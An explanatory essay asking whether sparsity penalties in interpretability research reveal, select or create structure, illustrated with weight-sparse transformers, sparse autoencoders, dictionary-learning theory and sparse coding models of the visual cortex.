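# Does sparsity pressure create interpretable structure in neural networks, or reveal it?

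## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network computes its answers by examining its internal parts. Many of the field's clearest results come from sparsity pressure, which means any penalty, constraint or selection rule that favours few active units, few nonzero weights or few parts in an explanation. Researchers apply this pressure both to networks during training and to the tools they use to study trained networks. They often find tidy structure this way, but it is much less clear whether ordinary networks have that structure too.

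In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while holding most of the connections at exactly zero. In one of these models, twelve components and nine connections are enough to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In a post announcing the paper, Gao described many of the team's circuits as simple enough to draw whole on a whiteboard. In an ordinary model that predicts code about equally well, the circuits for the team's set of small tasks were roughly sixteen times larger on average.

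The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of comparable ability, so they are unlikely to replace them. Much of the value of the whiteboard drawing therefore depends on what we can learn from it about the ordinary model. The ordinary model may close its quotes by the same mechanism, only harder to see among everything else it computes. It may also use a different mechanism, in which case the drawing is accurate only for an unusual model built to be easy to draw.

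### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a large arithmetic function arranged in layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output a is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A weight of zero amounts to a missing connection. A dense model is a network trained with no explicit sparsity pressure on its weights or activations, and nearly all its weights are nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), written for a general audience, describes each neuron as connecting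 to thousands of others in a dense model and to a few dozen in the company's sparse models.

Most current language models are transformers. They read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers read.

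A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is inside a quotation". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, the space with one axis per neuron. If the direction lies along a single axis, one neuron carries the feature, and a person can read the feature from that neuron's activation. A neuron that responds to a single feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires that changing a polysemantic neuron's activation affect the behaviour that goes with each of its features.

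The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours stored in two neurons, where a purple at (1, 1) is red and blue superposed.

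Three features stored in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, show why this can work and when it fails. If only one is active, at strength 1, then measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. ReLU removes the negative readings, which leaves exactly the right answer. If two are active together, each at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both active features are read at half strength. Overlapping storage causes little error as long as few features are active at once. It is worthwhile when far fewer features are active than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features.

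Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because theoretical work has shown that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. This matters because sparsity pressure can naturally be read as uncovering hidden features only if those features exist.

### Circuits and how to test them

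A circuit is a set of nodes and connections said to carry out one behaviour of a model. Node size varies widely between studies. Some count a whole attention head as one node. Gao and colleagues count each neuron and each channel of the residual stream as a node, and each nonzero weight as a connection.

Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means switching off part of the network and observing how its output changes. Zero ablation fixes an activation at zero, and mean ablation fixes it at its average over a large body of text. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour breaks when only the circuit is ablated. Gao and colleagues tested for both.

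Neither test quite establishes faithfulness, the degree to which an extracted explanation matches the original model's computation and not just its output on a task. Usage varies, and Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, call a circuit faithful if they can corrupt every connection outside it and still get the model's outputs. This standard is useful, but it tests only outputs, so a circuit could meet it through a computation that the full model never performs.

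### Measuring and imposing sparsity

L0 counts the nonzero entries of a vector, and L1 adds up their absolute values. For the vector (3, 0, 0, −4), L0 is 2 and L1 is 7. Researchers usually care about L0, but it is hard to train on. Training makes small changes, and a small change to a nonzero entry leaves the count the same, so an L0 penalty doesn't indicate which way to move. L1 falls smoothly as entries shrink, so it is the usual substitute. Unlike ordinary length, L1 depends on the choice of axes. It also shrinks the entries that ought to stay large. A top-k rule avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest entries and setting the others to zero.

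The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, uses these penalties on a network that has already finished training. Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe the procedure. They record a language model's activations on a body of text, train a second, auxiliary network to rebuild those activations from a few active units, and then work out what each unit responds to. The units of the auxiliary network are called latents. In the standard version, training minimises

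‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the recorded activation vector, z holds the latents' activations, and each column of D is the direction that one latent contributes. D is the "dictionary", and it normally has many more columns than h has entries. The first term measures the rebuilding error and the second is the L1 penalty, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. Nothing in the formula mentions meaning, or what the model goes on to do with h. If the latents turn out to be interpretable, that is an empirical finding.

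### Where the pressure acts

Sparsity pressure can enter at five places, and in only two of them does it shape a network's own training.

| Where the pressure acts | What must be few | What the pressure shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A code for data, such as images | Elements active in describing each item | The description of the data |
| Activations during training | Neurons active on each input | The network |
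| Weights during training | Nonzero connections | The network |
| The search for a circuit | Nodes or connections kept | The description of the network |
| A dictionary fitted afterwards | Latents active on each input | The description of the network |

The pressure in the second and fifth rows produces activation sparsity, where only a few units are active on any one input. In the third row it produces weight sparsity, where most connections are exactly zero. Gao's note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds the term circuit sparsity for the case where most features do not connect to most other features. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the neurons and residual channels as the features.

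Studies often combine several kinds of sparsity pressure. The quote-closing circuit comes from a model with a hard limit on its weights and a milder one on its activations, and the search that found the circuit also rewarded small size. Any of these three pressures could explain some of the circuit's tidiness.

### Reveal, select or create

There are three things the pressure might be doing.

Sparsity pressure may *reveal* structure that exists without it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers express this hope in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They suspect that many apparent connections between features in a dense model are "interference weights", useless side effects of squeezing features together. If researchers could identify and remove these weights, they might be left with a sparse model that reflects the real circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues offer evidence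 for existing structure in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that the MLP neurons of language models are already as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

Sparsity pressure may instead *select* one of several descriptions or solutions that fit about equally well. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that more than one circuit can preserve the same behaviour. They compared circuits from a dense transformer and a 75% weight-sparse one, both trained to predict steps in simple formal proofs. The two models seemed to share most of their important attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

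The pressure may instead *create* the structure, in which case a model trained without the pressure would lack it. The answer may differ between levels of detail. A sparse model and a dense one could follow the same overall algorithm while only the sparse one has neurons that a person can label.

Four comparisons help to tell these apart.

An **unpenalised twin** is a second network with the same architecture and training data but no sparsity penalty, which researchers can check for the same structure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, made this comparison for single weights. They switched off one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on fresh text. By their strictest standard, 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in a sparse model had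 a rule that passed, against 1.5% in its dense twin. So individually readable weights are largely a product of the pressure. The dense twin could still hold similar structure spread across many weights, which this test would miss.

A **null baseline** is the same analysis run where learned structure is known to be absent. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to transformers with random weights. In many settings, the latents scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as latents from trained models. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. However, latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from the later layers of trained networks were less tied to single tokens.

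One test is to repeat the procedure with different random seeds. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur from one seed to the next, which suggests that those that don't recur reflect selection. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because a strong penalty could push every run to the same solution whether or not an unpenalised model would ever reach it.

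**Known ground truth.** This comparison uses a model whose correct circuit is already known. Bhaskar and colleagues checked their circuit search on two small transformers compiled from written programs, so they knew the true circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* does the same for a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation of MLP layers as well as describing activations. In a toy model of Boolean logic, the tool could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour. This is the most decisive of the four comparisons, but also the furthest from real language models, whose true circuits nobody knows.

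### Two meanings of "artifact"

When critics call a tidy circuit an artifact of sparsity, they can mean either of two quite different things.

A training artifact is structure that exists in the penalised model but not in ordinary ones. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) provide a likely example in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They further trained finished language models with a penalty on attention connections between tokens, until fewer than 1% of those connections remained active. In GPT-2, a small older model, the most important attention heads before and after this training overlapped by about 40–50%. Individual connections overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that the penalty reorganised the computation as well as pruning it. They consider this a success because they aimed to make the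 computation simpler.

A measurement artifact is apparent structure that comes from the analysis procedure and is not in any trained model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated much of Gao and colleagues' work and then compared the extracted circuits with the models they came from. One node responded negatively to female names in the circuit but positively to male names in the full model. Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, though the model had no reason to have learned the task.

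Comparison with a dense twin cannot separate these two cases, because the twin would lack the structure in both. Separating them requires checking the circuit against the penalised model itself. Gao and colleagues raise a related concern about circuits built from SAEs, which they say "may reflect the chosen abstractions" as well as the model's true mechanisms. Drori's results support much the same concern about Gao and colleagues' own pruning method, but leave open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea.

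The distinction determines which models a finding applies to. If the quote-closing circuit is a training artifact, it is still a correct account of the model it was found in, but it would be a poor guide to models trained without the penalty. If it is a measurement artifact, there is no finding to generalize. Repeating the study on more models may then make matters worse, because the same search could produce the same neat circuit in each of them, dense or sparse, and the agreement would look like evidence that all networks work alike.

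## Why a sparsity penalty prefers one set of axes

The SAE objective, ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ summed over data vectors x with codes z, comes from older methods known as sparse coding or dictionary learning. Each column of the dictionary D may have length at most 1. Without that limit, halving every code and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction Dz.

The first term cannot choose between a code and a rotated version of it. If R is a rotation, then turning by R and turning back leaves everything where it was, so

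Dz = (DRᵀ)(Rz)

For any rotation R, the dictionary DRᵀ with the codes Rz reconstructs every data point as well as D with z. If the columns of D are at right angles to each other and have length 1, every rotation also satisfies the limit on column length. A rotation can therefore turn a latent that represents "inside a quotation" into a blend of several properties without making the reconstruction less accurate. Only the penalty or some other constraint on the code can favour one set of axes.

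### A rotation that changes the penalty

Suppose every data point lies at either (1, 0) or (0, 1). On the original axes, each code has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the codes to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Their ordinary length, or L2, is still 1, but their L1 rises from 1 to 1.41. At any angle θ the L1 is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is lowest when one term is zero, so the penalty picks out the original axes (though not their order or sign). The points with a given L2 form a circle, which looks the same from every angle, while the points with a given L1 form a diamond with its corners on the axes.

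The penalty also shrinks the code slightly. On the original axes, the best value for the active entry is 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. With λ at 0.2, that value is 0.9 and the total loss per data point is 0.19, compared with 0.26 at 45 degrees. Top-k rules avoid this shrinkage, but here it doesn't change which axes the penalty prefers.

This is a clear case of sparsity pressure revealing structure. Two sources produced the data, one at a time, so the data were already sparse in terms of those sources. Minimizing the penalty therefore recovered the sources without labels.

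### Factors that are not sparse

If we replace the two points with a cloud whose coordinates are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average absolute value of each coordinate is about 0.80, so the expected L1 is about 1.60. The cloud is round, so the expected L1 is the same at every rotation. In a finite sample, some angle will have the lowest L1 by chance and training will return it, but a fresh sample would give a different angle.

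When factors are evenly spread, the penalty is lowest on the wrong axes. If two independent factors take all values between −1 and 1 equally often, the expected L1 is 1.00 on the true axes and falls to its minimum, 0.94, at 45 degrees. The data fill a square, and turning it by 45 degrees lines it up with the diamond formed by points of equal L1. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* and confirmed it in simulation. They trained small networks on mixtures of six evenly spread factors, and neither sparsity penalties on activity, at a range of strengths, nor a sparsity penalty on the weights separated the factors. This toy result may not carry over to weight-sparse language models, because a feature such as "inside a quotation" is off most of the time.

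The table also includes a fourth kind of data, in which the factors are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

| Two factors | Expected L1, true axes | Expected L1, 45 degrees | Axes with the lowest L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active at a time, at strength 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | The true ones |
| Independent, Laplace | 2.00 | 2.12 | The true ones |
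| Independent, Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 | None |
| Independent, even between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | Those at 45 degrees |

The L1 penalty fails in the last two rows for different reasons. The square cloud contains information about its true axes, but the penalty misses them because it favors sparsity rather than statistical independence. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for axes along which the data are independent, can recover them. Whittington and colleagues note that ICA algorithms provably recover linearly mixed independent sources as long as the sources are not Gaussian. The round cloud is Gaussian, and two independent standard Gaussians are still independent after any rotation, so no method can recover its axes from the data.

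### When a sparse code is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, study whether a different dictionary could explain data generated from sparse codes equally well. They assume noiseless data of the form y = Aa, where A has m columns and each code a has at most k nonzero entries. A can have more columns than the data have dimensions, as in superposition. They define the sparse coding as unique if every other k-sparse coding of the same data, by a dictionary of the same size, differs only in the order and scale of its latents, since the data cannot determine either.

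Uniqueness holds under two conditions. The first, the spark condition, is that no two different k-sparse codes produce the same data point. The three directions 120 degrees apart used earlier to illustrate superposition satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because the first two features, each at strength 1, give the same point as the third at strength −1. The second is that the data include enough samples of enough different combinations of features.

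The simplest case, k = 1, shows why this determines the dictionary. Every data point then lies on one of m lines through the origin. Another dictionary with m columns that also uses one latent per point needs a column along each line, which uses all m of its columns. For k = 2, the points lie in planes, one for each pair of features. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 only along the direction of feature 1, so the planes determine the individual directions. Hillar and Sommer prove the general case with a longer combinatorial argument.

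They also illustrate the result with photographs. When they randomly compress small patches of natural images to half their size, the dictionary learned from the compressed patches looks like noise. But correlating its codes with the original patches recovers the edge-like filters that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images, so the codes survived the compression.

The guarantee is demanding, however. One version needs k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k active features. With 8 features and 2 active at a time, that is 84 samples. With 1,000 features and 10 active, it is about 3 × 10²⁴. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say they could be lowered. The other assumptions are harder to relax for a language model. An SAE leaves some reconstruction error, its user has to guess the number of features, and its training may stop at a poor solution.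 Most importantly, the theorem assumes that sparse codes generated the data. An SAE also returns a dictionary when fitted to a Gaussian cloud, so getting a dictionary doesn't show that this assumption holds.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves an impossibility result about disentangling, which means finding a representation where each true factor of the data affects only one entry. For any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new factor depends on every old one but the joint distribution stays the same. For example, one can stretch each factor into a Gaussian, rotate the result and undo the stretch. Someone who sees only the data cannot tell whether the original or the scrambled factors produced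 them, and a method that disentangles one set entangles the other.

This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because Hillar and Sommer also assume that the codes contain exact zeros and that the decoder only adds up directions. Scrambled factors generally need a nonlinear decoder, which no dictionary D can provide. So an SAE gets a definite answer only by assuming that features add linearly and that few are active at once. A language model may or may not store its features that way.

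Locatello and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image datasets with known true factors. Random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Those methods penalised dependence between entries rather than the number of active ones, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about SAEs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concedes that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, which may steer some models towards the true factors.

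### Energy costs and single-factor neurons

Other pressures besides sparsity can also align neurons with factors. Neuroscientists have long wondered why single neurons in the brain so often respond to one recognisable variable, and Whittington and colleagues derive this from two constraints. A neuron's firing rate cannot be negative, and firing uses energy, which they measure as mean squared activity. Penalising energy use this way is an L2 penalty, which is unchanged by rotation, so the preference for particular axes arises only when non-negativity is added.

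If two independent factors e₁ and e₂ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, a neuron that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has a minimum of −1.4, so it needs a constant baseline of 1.4 to stay non-negative. A neuron that carries e₁ alone needs a baseline of only 1. Both neurons have a variance of 1/3. Mean squared activity is the variance plus the square of the baseline, so it is 2.29 for the mixed neuron and 1.33 for the pure one. Whittington and colleagues prove that among linear codes with non-negative activity and a fixed total variance, those with the lowest energy give each neuron at most one factor. They extend this result to networks that receive only certain mixtures of the factors and must predict the mixture. In their simulations with small linear networks, removing any one of the constraints left the neurons mixed.

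The baseline argument depends on both factors reaching their extremes together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) turns this into an exact condition that doesn't require independence. Suppose two uncorrelated factors s₁ and s₂ each range from −1 to 1. Splitting them between two neurons requires two baselines of 1, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If the data include the corner where both factors equal −1, a neuron that carries s₁ + s₂ needs a baseline of 2, and its penalty of 2² = 4 is higher than the penalty for splitting. If that corner is empty and the sum never drops below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1.2, and its penalty of 1.2² = 1.44 is lower.

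For any two factors with mean zero, each signed so that it reaches at least as far above zero as below it, the cheapest code uses single-factor neurons exactly when

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. The angle brackets stand for the average over the data. The condition always holds if every combination of extreme values occurs somewhere in the data, however strongly the factors are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from pure neurons to mixed ones. In nonlinear networks the effect was less sharp but went the same way. Cutting off corners of the data mixed the neurons far more than adding correlations that left the corners in place.

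Dorrell and colleagues use the condition to explain a puzzle about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. In one experiment, which used fixed reward sites, rewards warped the cells' spatial pattern. In another, which alternated fixed sites with random ones, the cells continued to encode only position. With fixed sites alone, some combinations of position and reward never occurred. When the researchers trained networks on a simulated version, position and reward stayed in separate neurons until every room had fixed rewards.

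A rare corner may not count, though, because Dorrell and colleagues' theorem assumes perfect reconstruction. They also tested a dataset of four corner points, one of which appeared only 1% of the time. The neurons were pure when errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network reconstructed the rare point less accurately and its neurons were mixed. Ordinary networks always have some error, so how often a combination occurs matters, as well as whether it occurs at all.

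Ordinary training includes rough counterparts of these constraints. Dorrell and colleagues point out that ReLU keeps activations non-negative and that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, acts as the energy cost on weights. Ordinary training could therefore push a dense model somewhat towards single-factor neurons, even without sparsity pressure. But the theorem assumes more neurons than factors, so it doesn't cover superposition, where factors outnumber neurons.

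It also assumes that each neuron's activity is a linear function of the factors. Whittington and colleagues first published their more general theorem without that assumption, but they later issued a correction showing that the theorem fails without it. Their counterexample has four ReLU neurons in two opposed pairs. One pair carries the positive and negative parts of (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and the other does the same for (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Every neuron mixes both factors, but none needs a baseline, so the energy is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same size.

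Opposed pairs for e₁ and e₂ would also have an energy penalty of 0.67, so rotation again leaves it unchanged. Rotation does change the L1 penalty, but for these evenly spread factors the mixed pairs have the lower value, 0.94 compared with 1.00. SAE latents are typically non-negative and free to form such pairs, so non-negativity and an L1 penalty do not guarantee one factor per latent. Even for linear codes whose factors reach every corner of their joint range, Dorrell and colleagues could guarantee only that single-factor neurons have an L1 penalty no higher than that of mixed ones.

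### Concepts that are not single directions

So far each factor has had its own direction, but some concepts may not have one. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points around a circle.

Consider data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a code that allows one active latent with any positive strength. Each latent covers the arc nearest to its direction, and the code replaces each point with the closest point along that direction. With n evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is

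½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

The error is about 5% of the squared radius with 8 latents and about 1.3% with 16. Someone inspecting the first dictionary would report eight concepts, and someone inspecting the second would report sixteen. Both would find that each latent responds to a narrow, consistent range of inputs. But the data don't contain eight or sixteen separate concepts, and rotating all the arcs together by any angle would leave the error unchanged.

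Allowing two active latents removes the error altogether, since two neighbouring directions can reach every point between them. It does not remove the incentive to add latents, because the average L1 keeps falling:

| Latents around the circle | Squared error, one active | Average L1, two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.003 |

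The Gaussian cloud's average L1 also falls as latents are added, from 1.60 with four latents (two axes, each with a positive and a negative side) to 1.32 with eight and 1.27 with sixteen. A wider dictionary therefore lowers the penalty even on data with no preferred directions, so an SAE's use of its extra latents is not evidence that the extra concepts exist.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can capture a curved concept like this one. A fixed group of latents can span the space that contains the curve, as two axes span the plane of the circle, or the latents can act as landmarks spaced along the curve. Both are legitimate descriptions, but a person who reads latents one at a time would probably miss the circle in either case. In the first, each latent is meaningful only together with its partner. In the second, the person sees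 separate concepts and has to discover that they form a ring.

Hindupur and colleagues show that an SAE's assumptions about its data depend on its rule for switching latents on, as well as on the L1 penalty. A ReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that sets small activations to zero. A top-k SAE can separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of latents for every input and so assumes that all concepts are equally complex.

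The test of the flat-boundary assumption used two-dimensional data with clusters at different distances from the origin. The score measured how well the best latents matched each cluster, with 1 meaning no misses and no false alarms. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never above 0.5 on a cluster nearer the origin that no flat boundary could separate. The test of the top-k assumption used five clusters that varied in 6 to 126 dimensions. A top-k SAE accounted for 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions.

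Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE whose latents respond to how close an input is to a learned prototype, instead of to a direction. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters, but it also split one of the clusters into two, so it added structure of its own. The paper concludes that the choice of SAE "determines what can be seen at all". Its clusters never overlapped, whereas many features of a language model are active together. The exact scores therefore matter less than the finding that each design failed on data that violated its assumption.

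The true features of real networks are unknown, but we can still check whether equally accurate dictionaries agree. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) fitted top-k SAEs to image models, with and without an extra L1 penalty on the latents that the top-k rule would discard. They scored each latent by how similar its most strongly activating images were to one another. For one image classifier with 32 active latents, the penalty raised the average score from 0.346 to 0.474, while the share of variance explained barely changed, from 0.776 to 0.780. For another image model, the average score rose only from 0.586 to 0.594.

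In each case Jacquier and colleagues had chosen the penalty strength that gave the largest gain in this score without hurting reconstruction. This is a sensible way to get a readable dictionary, but it is also selection. The two dictionaries describe the same finished network about equally well, so reconstruction is no evidence that the more readable one is closer to what the network computes.

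## Sparse coding models of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists used sparse coding to explain the brain long before anyone applied it to language models. Their main test case was the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Models of V1 are useful for studying the effects of a sparsity penalty because researchers can change the images and the objective independently and compare the learned filters with recordings from real neurons.

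A V1 neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that best drives it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many V1 neurons, now called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at one orientation in one small part of the view. Their receptive fields are localised and oriented. They are also bandpass, so each cell responds best to stripes within a limited range of widths. A Gabor function, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its borders, describes most of these receptive fields well.

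Horace Barlow proposed that early sensory neurons form an efficient code by removing redundancy. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so neurons that each encoded one point would be largely redundant. In Barlow's ideal code, each neuron's activity is statistically independent of the others'. V1 has far more neurons than inputs, so the purpose of its code can't be to save space. Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, cite an estimate of roughly 100,000 neurons for an array of 196 input fibres. With that many neurons, a code could represent any one image using only a few elements from a large set.

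### Learning filters from photographs

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), tested whether this kind of sparsity is enough to produce simple-cell receptive fields. They took ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, filtered them to even out the strong low-frequency content, and cut them into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They modelled each patch I as a weighted sum of 192 basis functions φᵢ, with coefficients aᵢ, and minimised

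‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

where σ sets the scale of the coefficients. With S(x) = |x|, this is the L1 objective of the standard sparse autoencoder. Olshausen and Field also tried log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), with similar results.

Training alternates between two steps. In the inference step, the basis functions stay fixed while the coefficients for one patch settle according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

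(with a factor of 2 absorbed into λ). Here bᵢ measures how well basis function i matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much basis functions i and j overlap. The middle term makes overlapping functions compete to account for the same part of the patch, and the last term pulls coefficients towards zero. In the learning step, the coefficients stay fixed and each basis function moves slightly towards whatever the code failed to reconstruct:

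Δφᵢ ∝ aᵢ(I − Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ)

averaged over 100 patches. Olshausen and Field also rescaled the basis functions to keep the variance of every coefficient equal, which does the same job as the limit on column length in the SAE objective. Starting from random values, the basis functions stabilised after about 400,000 patches.

Nearly all of the learned filters became localised, oriented and bandpass. They resembled simple cells closely but not exactly. The filters had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while real cells have a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide.

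The coefficients also became sparser. Their kurtosis, which measures how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is and is zero for a Gaussian, rose from 7 with random basis functions to 20 with learned ones. Only this rise reflects learning, because the inference step pushes coefficients towards zero whatever basis functions it is given. Researchers who fit SAEs to language models now use random dictionaries as a baseline for much the same reason.

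Olshausen and Field ran three controls on artificial images whose components they knew. They built one set from a few active pixels, another from a few gratings that each filled the whole patch, and a third from a few overlapping Gabor functions. The algorithm recovered the components of all three sets using the same penalty, so a preference for small oriented filters is not built into the penalty. However, all three sets contained sparse components, so the controls don't show what the algorithm would return from data without any.

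### Orientation without edges

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows that a filter's appearance can be misleading. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, using only the correlations between pairs of pixels. When Olshausen and Field applied it to 8 × 8 patches of natural scenes, most of the 64 components spread across the whole patch and resembled no known cortical receptive field. But the first few had a clear orientation, which could be mistaken for a trace of the edges in the photographs.

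Olshausen and Field found that PCA produces identical-looking components from natural images and from noise. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, and an edge appears where the phases of many waves line up. To make the noise, they kept the amplitudes of natural images and randomized the phases. This destroys the edges but leaves the pairwise correlations unchanged, and PCA depends only on those correlations. They attribute the orientation of the first components to a combination of a few low-frequency waves, which carry most of the variance in both kinds of image.

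This comparison is a null baseline, and PCA's oriented filters fail it. Olshausen and Field do not report the same test for their sparse code, but it would probably pass. Phase-randomised noise is close to Gaussian, and evening out its spectrum turns it into roughly the round cloud discussed earlier, so localised, oriented filters would have no advantage over any others. If so, the filters they found depend on structure in natural images beyond pairwise correlations.

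### A gain of about 3%

If V1 has oriented filters because they make its code efficient, they should improve efficiency by a worthwhile amount. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured the improvement using ICA, which searches for independent axes and also produces localised, oriented filters from natural images. They compared ICA with other whitening transforms, which make all components of the data uncorrelated and equal in variance. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so comparing ICA's rotation with a random one isolates what the oriented filters contribute.

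Eichhorn and colleagues gave ICA favourable conditions. They tuned the algorithm to the measure they used to judge it and chose the image collection on which earlier work had reported ICA's largest advantage over PCA, more than 100% for colour images. They took about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels from these photographs of natural scenes around Bristol and repeated the analysis on ten samples.

Their first criterion was multi-information, which is the sum of the components' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

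Σ H(yᵢ) − H(y)

It is zero when the components are independent, so it measures the redundancy that the brain should remove according to Barlow's theory. For colour images, random whitening removed 4.07 bits per component relative to raw pixels, and ICA removed only 0.13 bits more, which was 3.2% of its total reduction. The percentage was about the same for larger patches.

The second criterion was average log-loss, which measures how well the probability model implied by a set of filters predicts new patches. Lower values are better.

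| Model | Share of redundancy reduction beyond random whitening, colour / grey | Log-loss in bits per component, colour / grey |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | – | 1.95 / 1.94 |
| PCA | 1.5% / 1.1% | 1.87 / 1.90 |
| ICA | 3.2% / 2.4% | 1.78 / 1.85 |
| Spherical model | – | 1.67 / 1.65 |

ICA did worse than PCA on the third criterion, the number of bits a patch needs for a given error in its pixels. Eichhorn and colleagues measured this by rounding off the coefficients, and found that PCA needed up to 1 bit per component less than ICA at the same error. PCA's axes are at right angles, so rounding confines each patch to a small cube, whereas ICA's skewed axes produce slanted cells with a larger average error. This result may matter least for V1, which has no need to compress images. Barlow later used the term "redundancy exploitation" to avoid suggesting that compression was the goal.

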